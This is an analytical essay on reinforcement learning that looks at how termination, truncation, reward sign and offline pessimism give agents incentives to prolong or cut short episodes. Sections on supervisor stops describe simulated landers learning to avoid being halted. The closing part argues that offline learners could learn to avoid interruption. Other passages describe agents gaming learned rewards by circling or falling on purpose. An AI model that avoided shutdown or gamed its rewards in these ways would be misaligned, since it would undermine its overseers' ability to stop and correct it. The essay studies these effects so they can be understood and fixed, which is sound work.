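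On a physical robot a reset takes time, and how the software accounts for that time affects how much the agent loses by failing. In *ReBound*, a tenth-scale car drives laps, and after each crash a separate controller backs it away from the wall. On one simulated course this recovery took 38 steps on average, or about two seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the driving that follows is worth about 68% of what it would be worth without the delay. If the software records the crash as a termination, that driving counts for nothing. *ReBound* calls the difference a "hidden collision penalty" because the reward formula doesn't contain it. The penalty is larger when the car recovers faster, because the driving left out would have been discounted less.

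In simulation, the hidden penalty from assigning zero value after a crash made the car somewhat more careful. Agents that treated crashes as terminations crashed in 70%, 87% and 73% of test runs on three courses, while agents that bootstrapped after a crash as though recovery took a single step crashed in every run. But a third group, whose targets discounted the later driving by the actual recovery time, crashed in only 3%, 30% and 33% of runs, even though those targets penalised crashes less than termination did.

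*ReBound*'s explanation is that the termination target drops almost to zero just before a crash, and the network failed to learn such a steep drop. The gentler target was easier to learn accurately. This can't be the whole explanation, because the third group also used a technique that subtracts the average reward from every reward to steady the learning, and without it that group crashed in 50% to 97% of runs. A stronger incentive to avoid an ending therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent gets better at avoiding it.

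### Time limits mistaken for endings

A time limit arrives whatever the agent does, so recording it as a termination does not teach the agent to avoid it, but does distort the agent's other estimates. Pardo and colleagues attribute this distortion to the agent's lack of a clock. Without one, the agent cannot distinguish a healthy posture at step 50 from the same posture at the limit. The learning target includes future reward at step 50 but not at the limit, so the agent's estimate ends up as an average of the two targets.

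If the agent spends a 200-step episode in one posture, the time limit looks like a 1-in-200 chance of ending at each step. At $\gamma=0.99$ and +1 per step, this lowers the value of staying up from 100 to about 67, so falling over appears to lose a third less value than it should. The apparent risk also depends on the agent's own behaviour. If it always leaves a state at once, the episode never times out there. Experience in a replay buffer therefore goes out of date as the policy changes.

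Pardo and colleagues propose two remedies. For tasks that last a fixed time, they give the learner the remaining time as an input, which they call time-awareness. For time limits that are only a convenience for training, they use partial-episode bootstrapping.

One experiment compared three agents under identical rewards on a small grid, with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move carried a penalty of 1, standing still carried none, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stood still. The bootstrapping agent learned to head for the more valuable goal, however far away it was.

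In another of their examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for jumping from state A to state B, but it can't leave B and loses 1 for every step it spends there. The best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step, which an agent that can track time can learn. The best available policy for an agent that can't track time is never to jump.

The hopper results show how much the mistake hurts performance. An earlier version of the paper by Pardo and colleagues reports 40 training runs with 200-step episodes, followed by tests of up to a million steps. Among the standard agents, the longest test lasted 7,238 steps. Agents with bootstrapping did much better, though only 7 of the 40 runs produced a hopper that lasted the full million. Agents also trained only on short episodes in a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. The best bootstrapping agent reached 36 targets in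 a test episode, against 21 for the best standard agent.

Pardo and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which Q-learning got rapidly worse as its replay buffer grew. When the learner bootstrapped at the 200-step limit, buffer size hardly affected its performance.

Software now largely distinguishes termination from truncation. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a library that makes the distinction part of its standard interface. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast training routines, adds a third case for the edge of a batch of data, where the episode continues outside the batch.

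A supervisor's emergency stop can also be recorded as either a termination or a truncation. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned the policy of a simulated lunar lander whose flights a supervisor could halt. As a check, they set the added reward to zero everywhere, including at the stops, which should have left the policy unchanged. When they recorded stops as terminations, the lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They recommend recording stops as truncations.

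They attribute the result to the termination alone, but the two-action world suggests that something else contributed. When all rewards are zero, the values of End and Continue both stay at zero, so neither is better. The lander's training objective also included terms that scored how closely it followed its earlier policy, and a stopped agent can't collect those either. Presumably they were positive often enough to act as a reward for staying in the air.

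### When failure looks attractive

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, examines termination bias, a learner's tendency to end episodes early when rewards are negative. Software libraries set the value of terminal states to zero because zero seems to carry no information, but he points out that this is true only if rewards average about zero. When every step has a negative reward, zero is the highest value available, and the learner can reach it quickly by failing.

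In one of his tests, the agent has to keep a simulated double pendulum upright. The normal reward is at most 10 per step, and the episode ends if the pendulum falls. In a second version, he subtracted 10 from every reward so that none was positive. He then set the value of the state after an ending to zero, to the network's own estimate (as if the episode had continued), or to a deliberately low number. He ran each combination 12 times, using one algorithm based on PPO and one based on SAC, a common off-policy method. The scores below use the original rewards.

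| Value after an ending | PPO-based, positive | PPO-based, negative | SAC-based, positive | SAC-based, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 35.6 | 8,662 | 35.5 |
| Network's estimate | 1,031 | 61.2 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately low | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

At no more than 10 points per step, a score of 35.6 means that the pendulum fell after about four steps. Kobayashi presents this as a failure to find the best policy, reasoning that subtracting a constant should leave the best policy unchanged. That is true when all episodes are equally long, but these episodes vary in length, so the constant-shift formula applies. The best agents scored about 9.36 per step over the task's usual 1,000 steps. After the subtraction, that is −0.64 per step, or a discounted return of about −64 at $\gamma=0.99$. Falling after four steps gives a return of about −4. The agents that dropped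 the pendulum had therefore found a very good policy for the rewards they received, though not the intended one.

His remedy changes the target at an ending to

$$y=r+\gamma V(s')-\tilde U,\qquad \tilde U\ge 0,$$

where $V(s')$ is the network's own estimate for the final state. Ending therefore never looks better than an ordinary step into the same state would. With his default settings and $\gamma=0.99$, the deduction is roughly

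$$\tilde U\approx 0.12\left(\,|V(s')-V(s)|+\left|\frac{r}{1-\gamma}-V(s)\right|\,\right).$$

The first term is large if the last step changed the estimated value sharply. The second is large if repeating the latest reward forever would be worth much more or less than the current estimate. Both are small when little is changing, as when a robot arm rests on its target, and larger when a pendulum is toppling. In the two-action world with −1 per step, if the final state gets the same value as the live state, both estimates converge to −10. End stays below Continue until they converge, so ending early no longer looks better to the learner.

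Kobayashi also tested the method on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, which had to swing with all its joints moving together. The reward was always negative. An episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than one ampere, but the reward did not depend on current, so the robot could learn to limit it only from the endings. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to fail as quickly as possible. With the network's own estimate, it kept failing and never reduced the current. With the deliberately low value, it kept the current down and learned to swing.

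The robot results come from only three runs per method, and the simulation results are more mixed. The SAC-based agent did fairly well on the negative pendulum with the network's own estimate and no deduction. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, the agent scored 66 with the deliberately low value and 135 with the network's own estimate, although results varied widely between runs. Kobayashi suggests that too low a value can cause excessive exploration, because the agent keeps looking for something better than the ending it has found.

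### Reacting to hazards or prolonging episodes

An agent that avoids falling may have learned only that certain postures lead to low returns, or it may have learned more generally to prolong episodes by any available means. Either would keep a hopper upright in its usual environment, so telling which it learned requires testing it under different conditions.

The two-action world illustrates a purely local reaction. If the program gets two new actions after training, Stop, which ends the episode, and Wait, which doesn't, it gives both a value of zero. At first it will avoid both equally, because what it learned about End does not carry over to either. A test with an unfamiliar ending therefore also needs an equally unfamiliar action that doesn't end the episode. If the program avoided both, that would show only that it prefers familiar actions.

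Unlike a table, a neural network can generalise between similar states, so a hopper might avoid a posture that merely resembles a fall. A more demanding test would train an agent on several unrelated hazards that share a warning signal, then show it the signal with a new hazard. If the agent avoided the new hazard the first time, but ignored equally new objects without the signal, it would have learned something about endings in general. If it avoided the hazard only after the hazard had ended several episodes, a learned reaction could explain its behaviour. The same question of whether avoidance extends to a new kind of ending arises with shutdown, which few agents encounter in training.

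Researchers could also offer a new way to lengthen the episode that involves no hazard, such as a lever that adds 100 steps. An agent with a general tendency to prolong episodes should pull the lever if it can tell what the lever does, even if it has never earned reward from doing so, while an agent that only reacts to hazards has no reason to pull it. Researchers could instead let the episode continue after a fall. An agent with a learned reaction would keep avoiding falls until new experience changed its estimates, whereas one that tracked endings should adjust sooner if it could detect the new rule.

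The diving hopper of Pardo and colleagues is informative because its behaviour depended on the time left, so it was not reacting to low postures alone. But it does not provide such a test, because the hopper had practised the final steps of the episode throughout its training.

Long episodes alone are weak evidence that a learner seeks to prolong them. Pronovost and colleagues also trained landers whose only reward was −1 whenever the supervisor stopped them. In one setting, the supervisor stopped any lander that descended too fast near the ground. Some of these landers learned to stay away from the ground, which looks much like prolonging the flight, but they were trained only to avoid being stopped.

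## Experiments with learned and constant rewards

Some of the clearest evidence on survival incentives comes from experiments without a hand-written reward. In adversarial imitation learning, the designer supplies recordings of an expert, and a formula converts a classifier's output into the agent's reward. The task doesn't determine whether the formula gives positive or negative rewards, so if agents act differently under a positive formula than under a negative one, the sign is a likely cause.

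### Turning a classifier into a reward

Training repeats a cycle. The agent acts for a while with its current policy. The classifier then trains on the expert's and the agent's actions, each paired with the state it was taken in. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that a given pair came from the expert. A formula converts $D$ into a reward for each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy. If the agent imitated the expert perfectly, the classifier could do no better than output 0.5 everywhere. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

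The formula $-\log(1-D)$ always gives a positive reward and $\log D$ a negative one. A third formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can have either sign.

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

All three reward functions increase with $D$, so the agent gets more reward by resembling the expert. They differ in the value of $D$ at which the reward is zero, which matters when an episode can end early and the reward afterwards is zero.

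### Why circling can beat finishing

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem in a world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent might instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

The first move makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the agent's, so a well-trained classifier gives it $D=1/2$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but a quarter of the agent's, so it gets $D=2/3$. The expert never moves back, so that move gets $D=0$. Under $-\log(1-D)$ the three rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the two returns are

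$$\text{expert: } 0.693+1.099\gamma\approx1.78,$$

$$\text{one loop: } 0.693+0+0.693\gamma^2+1.099\gamma^3\approx2.44.$$

The detour has a higher return than the expert's route. For the expert's route to have the higher return, the reward for the first move would have to be below about 0.022, which is $(1-\gamma^2)/\gamma$ times the reward for the last move. With the actual rewards, this route has the higher return only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73. The paper prints the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number and so doesn't affect which route has the higher return.

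Retraining the classifier doesn't easily stop the agent from circling. An agent that circles forever still makes the expert's first move half the time, so $D$ stays at 1/2 for that move and the agent's return is about 35. Finishing would be better only if the last move earned more than about 34.5, which requires $D$ to be within about $10^{-15}$ of 1 for that move.

Even a perfect judge of single actions would not help. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, by Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, considers a classifier that gives a reward $R$ for every expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect $R$, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions without ever finishing, which is worth

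$$\gamma R+\gamma^3R+\gamma^5R+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R.$$

That exceeds $R$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618, however long the route to the goal was. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is nearly $50R$.

### Rewards with no information in them

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much of an agent's success came from the reward formula alone by training a Hopper agent with an untrained classifier that always output 0.5. Every action in every state therefore earned a reward of 0.693. The agent saw no demonstrations, but it still scored around 1,000 on Hopper's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

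A hopper that just stands still also scores about 1,000, so this agent may have learned little more than to stay upright. But nothing in its reward favoured being upright. Its actions could affect its total reward only by changing the length of the episode, so the obvious explanation is that it learned to avoid losing reward after a fall.

Falling is a rather special way for an episode to end, though. The torso tilts for several steps first, so the agent can detect the fall from its inputs and correct it with the same motors it uses to hop. A switch-off might come without warning, and the agent might not be able to prevent it with its motors.

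Jena and colleagues ran the same kind of test where the right thing to do is to finish. They used five small grid worlds:

- In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal square.
- In DoorKey, it has to fetch a key and unlock a door to get to the goal.
- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, it should open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
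- In DistShift, it has to cross a room to a goal, and touching lava also ends the episode.

Each success rate below comes from 60 test runs, 20 for each of three trained agents, so one bad training run can change it a lot.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
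| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Even with 1,000 expert runs to learn from, agents trained with the learned positive reward almost never finished the task, and their episodes ran to the time limit. A constant reward of +0.69, with which a hopper had learned to stay upright, was useless here because these episodes end when the agent succeeds.

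A constant reward of −0.69 gives the agent a reason to end the episode but no information about how to end it. In Empty, the only way to end the episode is to reach the goal, so the constant reward was enough. In RedBlueDoors, the agent never succeeded, presumably because opening the blue door straight away ends the episode sooner. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues think the agent went to the nearest door, which is the red one a quarter of the time. With the learned reward $\log D$, success rose to 83% in RedBlueDoors and 93% in GoToDoor, so the classifier helped on both tasks.

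The *DERAIL* suite tests more systematically for a bias towards long or short episodes, using a pair of EarlyTerm tasks. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode early by moving to a third. One task gives +1 per step, so staying is best, and the other gives −1, so leaving is best. An algorithm that does well on one and badly on the other probably has such a bias.

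Three public implementations of GAIL learned from demonstrations by an optimal expert. Two of them matched the expert when the agent should stay in the episode, but did worse than random actions when it should end the episode. The third did the reverse. The results cover 15 training runs each. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one task could easily have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or doesn't work at all.

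An algorithm that learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour performed differently in each run, from expert level to no better than random. *DERAIL* traces this variation to the clips' equal length, the problem Knox and colleagues had analysed. The algorithm could not learn even the sign of the reward from the comparisons, so the agent kept whatever reward its network had started with.

### Learning a reward for the time after the end

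Agents trained with the positive formula, $-\log(1-D)$, also failed completely on more realistic tasks, even with 600 demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. In one task the gripper had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block against another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset provided the demonstrations.

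Their remedy is to stop assuming that the absorbing state is worth zero. The software adds that state to the end of each recorded episode, from the expert and the agent alike, and marks it with an extra input set to 1 while all the other inputs are 0. The classifier then scores it like any other state, which gives it a reward $r_a$. The return from the last real step becomes

$$r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_a,$$

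so at $\gamma=0.99$ the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times over. (Using this expression directly made training much less stable, so they let the value network learn the sum through ordinary updates.)

If the expert always finishes and the agent keeps circling, the absorbing state appears mostly in the expert's data, so $D$ is high there and finishing becomes very valuable. If the expert is a hopper that never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data, so $D$ is low there. Suppose $D$ is 0.01 after a fall and 0.5 on ordinary steps. With $\log D$ as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, lying on the ground forever is worth about −460 and standing forever about −69. If the value after a fall were set to zero, as is usual, falling would look better than standing.

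The remedy should also keep the hopper from learning to stay up when the classifier is untrained. If $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, including after the episode ends, every policy has the same return, so staying up does not increase the hopper's return.

With the remedy, the arm learned both tasks quickly. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the learned absorbing-state reward, since the algorithm in the paper's appendix also uses the two-signed formula. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a large comparison of design choices, separates the two effects by testing several reward formulas with and without the absorbing state. On tasks whose episodes vary in length, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas without the absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared with it. The formula's lead therefore seems to have come largely from its bias towards long episodes,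 which happened to suit those tasks.

Jena and colleagues object that the remedy treats all endings alike, because touching lava and reaching the goal lead to the same absorbing state. If the expert always ends at the goal, the classifier learns that being in that state is expert-like, and the agent can collect the absorbing-state reward however the episode ends. The last real step can still earn more for the goal than for the lava, but that is one step's reward against 99 steps of absorbing-state reward. In GoToDoor, where three of the four doors are wrong, their agents with a learned absorbing-state reward succeeded only 26% of the time.

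The argument seems right, but the evidence for it is weaker. The paper tested its own on-policy version of the method, while the original was off-policy. This version reached only 83% on DoorKey, which has a single ending, so some of its trouble must have come from something other than treating different endings alike. The paper suggests unstable learning of the absorbing state's reward as a possible cause. A separate marker for each kind of ending might answer the objection, at least where the software can tell the endings apart.

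The documentation of imitation, a software library for these algorithms, raises a broader objection. Episodes end when the agent fails in CartPole, where it balances a pole, and when it succeeds in MountainCar, where it drives up a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, because the termination condition already supplies the rest of the information it needs. Learning the absorbing state's reward lets every algorithm use this information equally well, but doesn't remove it. The library therefore stops with an error by default if a user trains GAIL on episodes of varying length.

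### Later tests of the same formulas

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The positive formula, $-\log(1-D)$, scored at least 0.91 on every task, on a scale where the expert scores about 1. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought.

The choice of tasks can explain this. In four of them the agent has to walk or hop, and a fall ends the episode, so a bias towards long episodes helps. The other two, HalfCheetah and Reacher, always run to their time limit, so the bias has no effect. None of the six requires the agent to finish early. The results for $\log D$ also fit this explanation. It scored 1.10 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Reacher, and between −0.004 and 0.02 on the four tasks with falls.

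Wang's results are a bigger problem for the two-signed formula, which Jena and colleagues had proposed as neutral. It did best on their grids, but scored roughly zero on three of Wang's four tasks where the agent can fall. Kostrikov and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this. Early in training, the agent is easy to tell from the expert, so $D$ is low and the two-signed formula gives mostly negative rewards. The agent then learns to fall over before it learns to walk. In the grids, encouraging the agent to end the episode early does less harm because one of the endings is the goal. The learning algorithm also matters. On one of Wang's walking tasks, the two-signed formula did poorly with PPO but very well with an off-policy method.

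*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 16 training runs per result. On robot tasks with a fixed length of 1,000 steps, the two-signed formula did slightly better than $-\log(1-D)$. On miniature Atari games, where episodes vary in length, both it and $\log D$ did badly. The researchers think this is probably because both formulas give mostly negative rewards, which encourages agents to end the game early. They had also tried making the games a fixed length, but performance dropped so much that they returned to variable lengths. That drop would be expected if the endings had been helping the agents.

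Their main project was to have a language model invent new formulas. After 200 candidates, the best one was

$$r=\tfrac12\,D\,[\tanh(x)+1],\qquad x=\log D-\log(1-D),$$

which is always between 0 and 1. The search ran on a game with variable-length episodes, so it is perhaps no surprise that it settled on a positive formula. But a survival bonus can't be the whole of its advantage, because it also beat $-\log(1-D)$, which is positive too. One difference is in what an agent earns for clumsy play. At $D=0.14$, the old formula gives 0.15 per step and the new one gives about 0.004, so merely lasting longer is worth far less unless the agent also resembles the expert.

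The original problem persists in recent work. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that under positive learned rewards, agents on manipulation tasks may "stay alive" and never complete the task. It describes a fix that puts an upper limit on the reward and subtracts that limit, so that every reward is negative. This deliberately replaces a survival bonus with a termination bias. The fix makes sense for tasks where only success ends the episode, but Jena's results suggest that it would be riskier where failure can also end it.

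### How large an alive bonus should be

Designers who write the reward themselves can vary the bonus directly. *Learning to Locomote* trained a simulated two-legged walker ten times with each of three alive bonuses (0, 1 and 5 per step), then excluded the bonus when scoring the walkers. Those trained with a bonus of 1 scored much higher than the others. With no bonus the walkers ended up falling forward, and with a bonus of 5 they balanced and never took a step.

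A rough calculation helps explain why a bonus of 5 is too large. Suppose an agent still learning to walk has a 1% chance of falling at each step if it tries to walk, while standing still is safe. If the bonus is $b$ and walking earns an extra $m$ per step, then at $\gamma=0.99$ walking is worth $(b+m)/0.0199$ and standing is worth $b/0.01$. Walking is better only if $m$ is greater than about $0.99b$, which is about 1 per step with a bonus of 1 and about 5 with a bonus of 5.

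Under any of the three bonuses, a walker that never fell would earn more than an agent that stood still, so the best policy is always to walk. The bonus affected whether the agent learned to do so. With no bonus, an agent that can't yet walk has little future reward to lose by falling, and it earns some reward by lunging forward as it falls. Falling still cuts off all the reward a skilled walker would have gone on to earn, but the agent has no experience of earning that reward.

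Agents are also more likely to settle for standing still when it is easy to do. In another experiment in *Learning to Locomote*, the policy chose target angles for the joints instead of torques. A fixed set of angles is enough to hold a standing pose, and agents tended to find one, collect the bonus and stop improving. To avoid this, the researchers started episodes from a wider range of poses until the agent had a basic gait, then returned to the normal start.

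These results come from one learning algorithm and fairly simple simulated bodies, so the best value of 1 is unlikely to carry over to other robots. Current humanoids are still trained with a constant bonus, which in *HuMBLE* also serves to keep the total reward positive. One of Wang's reward formulas had much the same effect as too large a bonus. When the reward was $D$ itself, which runs from 0 to 1, the imitating hopper matched the expert. When it was $e^D$, which is never below 1, the hopper's score fell to 0.56 and a two-legged walker's fell from 1.08 to 0.24. Wang suspects that the guaranteed 1 per step hurt learning early in training, when agents earned it for behaviour nothing like the expert's.

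## Experiments with fixed datasets and misleading rewards

In the imitation experiments, agents with a positive reward prolonged their episodes and agents with a negative one ended them early. But when an agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, the sign of the reward sometimes makes almost no difference. In experiments by Li and colleagues, for instance, simulated hoppers often stayed upright and hopped forward even when trained on the negative of their normal reward.

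### Three wrong rewards

The recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline learning. They covered three simulated robots: the hopper, the two-legged walker2d, and halfcheetah, a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. Each robot has five datasets. The "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one, and "expert" from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" combines medium and expert recordings, and "medium-replay" contains experience from many different policies.

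Li and colleagues kept the recorded movements and replaced the reward for every step with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They then trained agents with five algorithms:

- ATAC and PSPI look for low value estimates that still fit the data.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.
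- The decision transformer predicts which action would come next in a recording with a given return.

With a second set of tasks and a safety benchmark, the project took about 16,000 training runs.

The table shows ATAC's average scores on the true reward, over 10 agents and 50 episodes each. A random policy scores about 0, and an expert scores about 100. The numbers in brackets are average episode lengths in steps. The "Copying" agent only imitates the recorded actions.

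| Dataset | Recordings | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1 (22) | 4 (93) | 6 (79) | 23 (714) | 18 (553) | 31 (959) |
| Hopper, medium | 44 (457) | 53 (541) | 85 (808) | 94 (1,000) | 92 (999) | 92 (998) |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 (197) | 27 (345) | 102 (1,000) | 66 (905) | 77 (909) | 48 (910) |
| Walker2d, medium | 62 (840) | 68 (895) | 87 (977) | 77 (1,000) | 77 (998) | 73 (1,000) |
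| Halfcheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

On the medium hopper dataset, agents trained on any of the wrong rewards scored higher than agents trained on the true one. They also stayed up for nearly the whole episode, although the recorded hoppers had fallen after 457 steps on average. Imitation alone can't explain this, because agents that only imitated the data fell after 541 steps.

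An agent can last a long episode without doing its task. On the random data, the hoppers with negated rewards had the highest score, 31, which is about what a hopper earns by standing still for 1,000 steps. On medium-replay, PSPI's hoppers with negated rewards stayed up for all 1,000 steps and also scored 31. The negated reward penalises speed, so standing still makes sense. On the medium data, the hoppers' scores suggest that they still moved forward at about two metres per second, presumably because those recordings contained little standing.

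The true reward did have some influence on these agents. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of most algorithms, mainly to vary the algorithm's pessimism, and kept the setting that scored best on the true reward. Choosing among four settings can't teach a robot to hop, but someone without access to the true reward might get worse results. The choice was also noisy. For example, PSPI's hoppers trained with random rewards on medium-expert data scored 101 in the two tuning runs and 59 in the final ten.

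### Why leaving the data looks bad

The cause is the pessimism of offline algorithms. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as subtracting from each value estimate a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. The policy then avoids anything the data cover poorly, even if it would have been good.

Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) is a simple example. If the data contain action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times, its estimate is

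$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\hat V(s')-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is averaged over the recorded next states and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the data never contain the action, PEVI gives it a fixed minimum value.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a five-by-five grid. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key, which gives a reward of +1. Touching lava gives −1 and other steps give −0.01, except that the agent can stay at the key without penalty once it gets there. In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the agent follows the best route to the key. In the other 400, it walks into the lava, and the recording stops there.

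An agent that copies the most common action walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI reaches the key and gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether it trains on the true reward or on any of the wrong ones.

To simplify the calculation, suppose every reward is 0, $\beta$ is 0, and the minimum value is −1. No recording shows what happens after the lava, so PEVI assigns −1 to whatever comes next. Working backwards, it assigns the same value to every earlier step on the lava route. The recordings of the key route continue until the last step, so every step on that route is worth 0. Where the routes separate, the agent heads for the key because 0 is higher than −1. The rewards are the same on both routes, so the agent avoids the lava only because the recordings of that route stop early.

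With negated rewards, touching lava earns +1 and reaching the key earns −1. If the minimum value is −5, the lava route is worth about −4 and the key route −0.92, so the agent still goes to the key. But if the minimum value is −1, the lava route is worth about 0, and the agent walks into the lava. Pessimism therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh any incorrect reward for leaving the data.

### An unwritten constraint

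Li and colleagues prove that something similar happens in general. Let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 if the data never contain action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if they do. For a recorded reward $\tilde r$, right or wrong, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}\le 0,$$

where $V^\pi_f$ is the expected discounted sum of $f$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. In words, the agent earns as much of the recorded reward as it can without ever leaving the data. This is the survival instinct in mathematical form.

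None of the algorithms imposes this constraint explicitly. It arises because the data contain no information about rewards elsewhere, and a pessimistic algorithm has to find a policy that does well even if those rewards are very low. For example, the reward could be $\tilde r-\lambda c_\mu$, which matches the data exactly but subtracts $\lambda$ for every step outside them. If $\lambda$ is large, only a policy that stays within the data can do well under this reward. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms have this property, but their proofs don't cover IQL, CQL or the decision transformer.

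Copying actions from the data is not enough, because the constraint applies to all future steps. Every step towards the lava is in the data, so an agent that checks only its next action detects no problem until it reaches the lava.

Li and colleagues' main theorem also requires the data to include everything the best policy does and to have a positive bias. A dataset has a positive bias if every policy that stays within the data and does about as well as possible on the wrong reward is also close to the best on the true reward. If the algorithm is also pessimistic enough, the theorem guarantees that with enough data the trained policy will be close to the best and will rarely leave the data. They call offline learning "doubly robust" because either a correct reward or a positive bias is enough.

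The theorem relies heavily on the positive-bias condition, which comes close to assuming that staying within the data solves the task. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often that condition holds.

### When staying within the data is enough

Expert data meets the condition almost by definition, since a policy can stay within it only by acting like the expert. On the halfcheetah expert dataset, ATAC scored between 92 and 94 regardless of the reward used in training.

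Recordings of mediocre behaviour can also meet this condition if the longer recordings are the better ones, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. This bias is clear in the hopper's medium data, where scores are almost proportional to episode length because a hopper that falls early stops earning reward. An agent that stays in situations where the recordings continue will therefore also avoid the mistakes that ended them.

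Halfcheetah is a useful comparison because all its recordings are equally long, so there is no length bias. Without expert data, agents trained with the wrong rewards did no better than copying in most cases. On medium-expert data they did much worse. That dataset contains both half-trained and expert running, so the agent needs the reward to choose between them. ATAC scored 92 with the true reward and 41 with the negated reward, which is about the level of the medium recordings.

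The medium-replay data cause a similar problem for the hopper because they come from so many different policies. Switching from medium to medium-replay data raised ATAC's score from 85 to 102 with the true reward, but lowered it from 92 to 48 with the negated reward. The hoppers trained on medium-replay data with the negated reward still stayed up for about 910 steps, so they had found a way to survive without moving forward very fast. Researchers usually recommend collecting the most varied data possible, but Li and colleagues point out that this can backfire if the reward is unreliable.

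They also propose a measure of positive bias. To calculate it, they take the worst of the agents trained on the three wrong rewards, subtract its true return from the best achievable return, and divide the best achievable return by the difference. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for halfcheetah's medium-expert data. Calculating the measure requires running the agents and scoring them on the true reward, so it is more useful for checking a benchmark than for choosing data when the true reward is unknown.

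### What happened to the recorded falls

An implicit survival bonus can't explain the hoppers that stayed up under negated rewards. Nearly every step of hopping had a negative reward, so with the usual value of zero after a fall, the best policy would have been to fall immediately.

That zero never appeared in the agents' training data. Li and colleagues had deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker2d data before training on the wrong rewards, so that falling would take an agent outside its data. Removing only the terminal label would not have worked, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of the real next state when a robot falls.

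After the deletion, the recordings stop just before the fall, so the agent has no data about what comes next. ATAC's settings let it value unknown outcomes as low as twice the return from receiving the worst reward forever. Suppose that the worst recorded reward is −4 per step, hopping earns −3 per step, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Hopping forever is then worth −300. A recorded fall would have been worth 0, but the agent can value leaving the data as low as −800, so it keeps hopping.

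This difference matters when someone interrupts an agent. Recording the interruption as a truncation normally keeps an online learner from learning to avoid it, because the learner bootstraps from the state where the agent was stopped. A pessimistic offline learner also bootstraps from that state, but may estimate its value as very low if no recording continues from there. The offline learner could then learn to avoid interruption because of the truncation. Li and colleagues list supervisors who stop a run early as one source of length bias.

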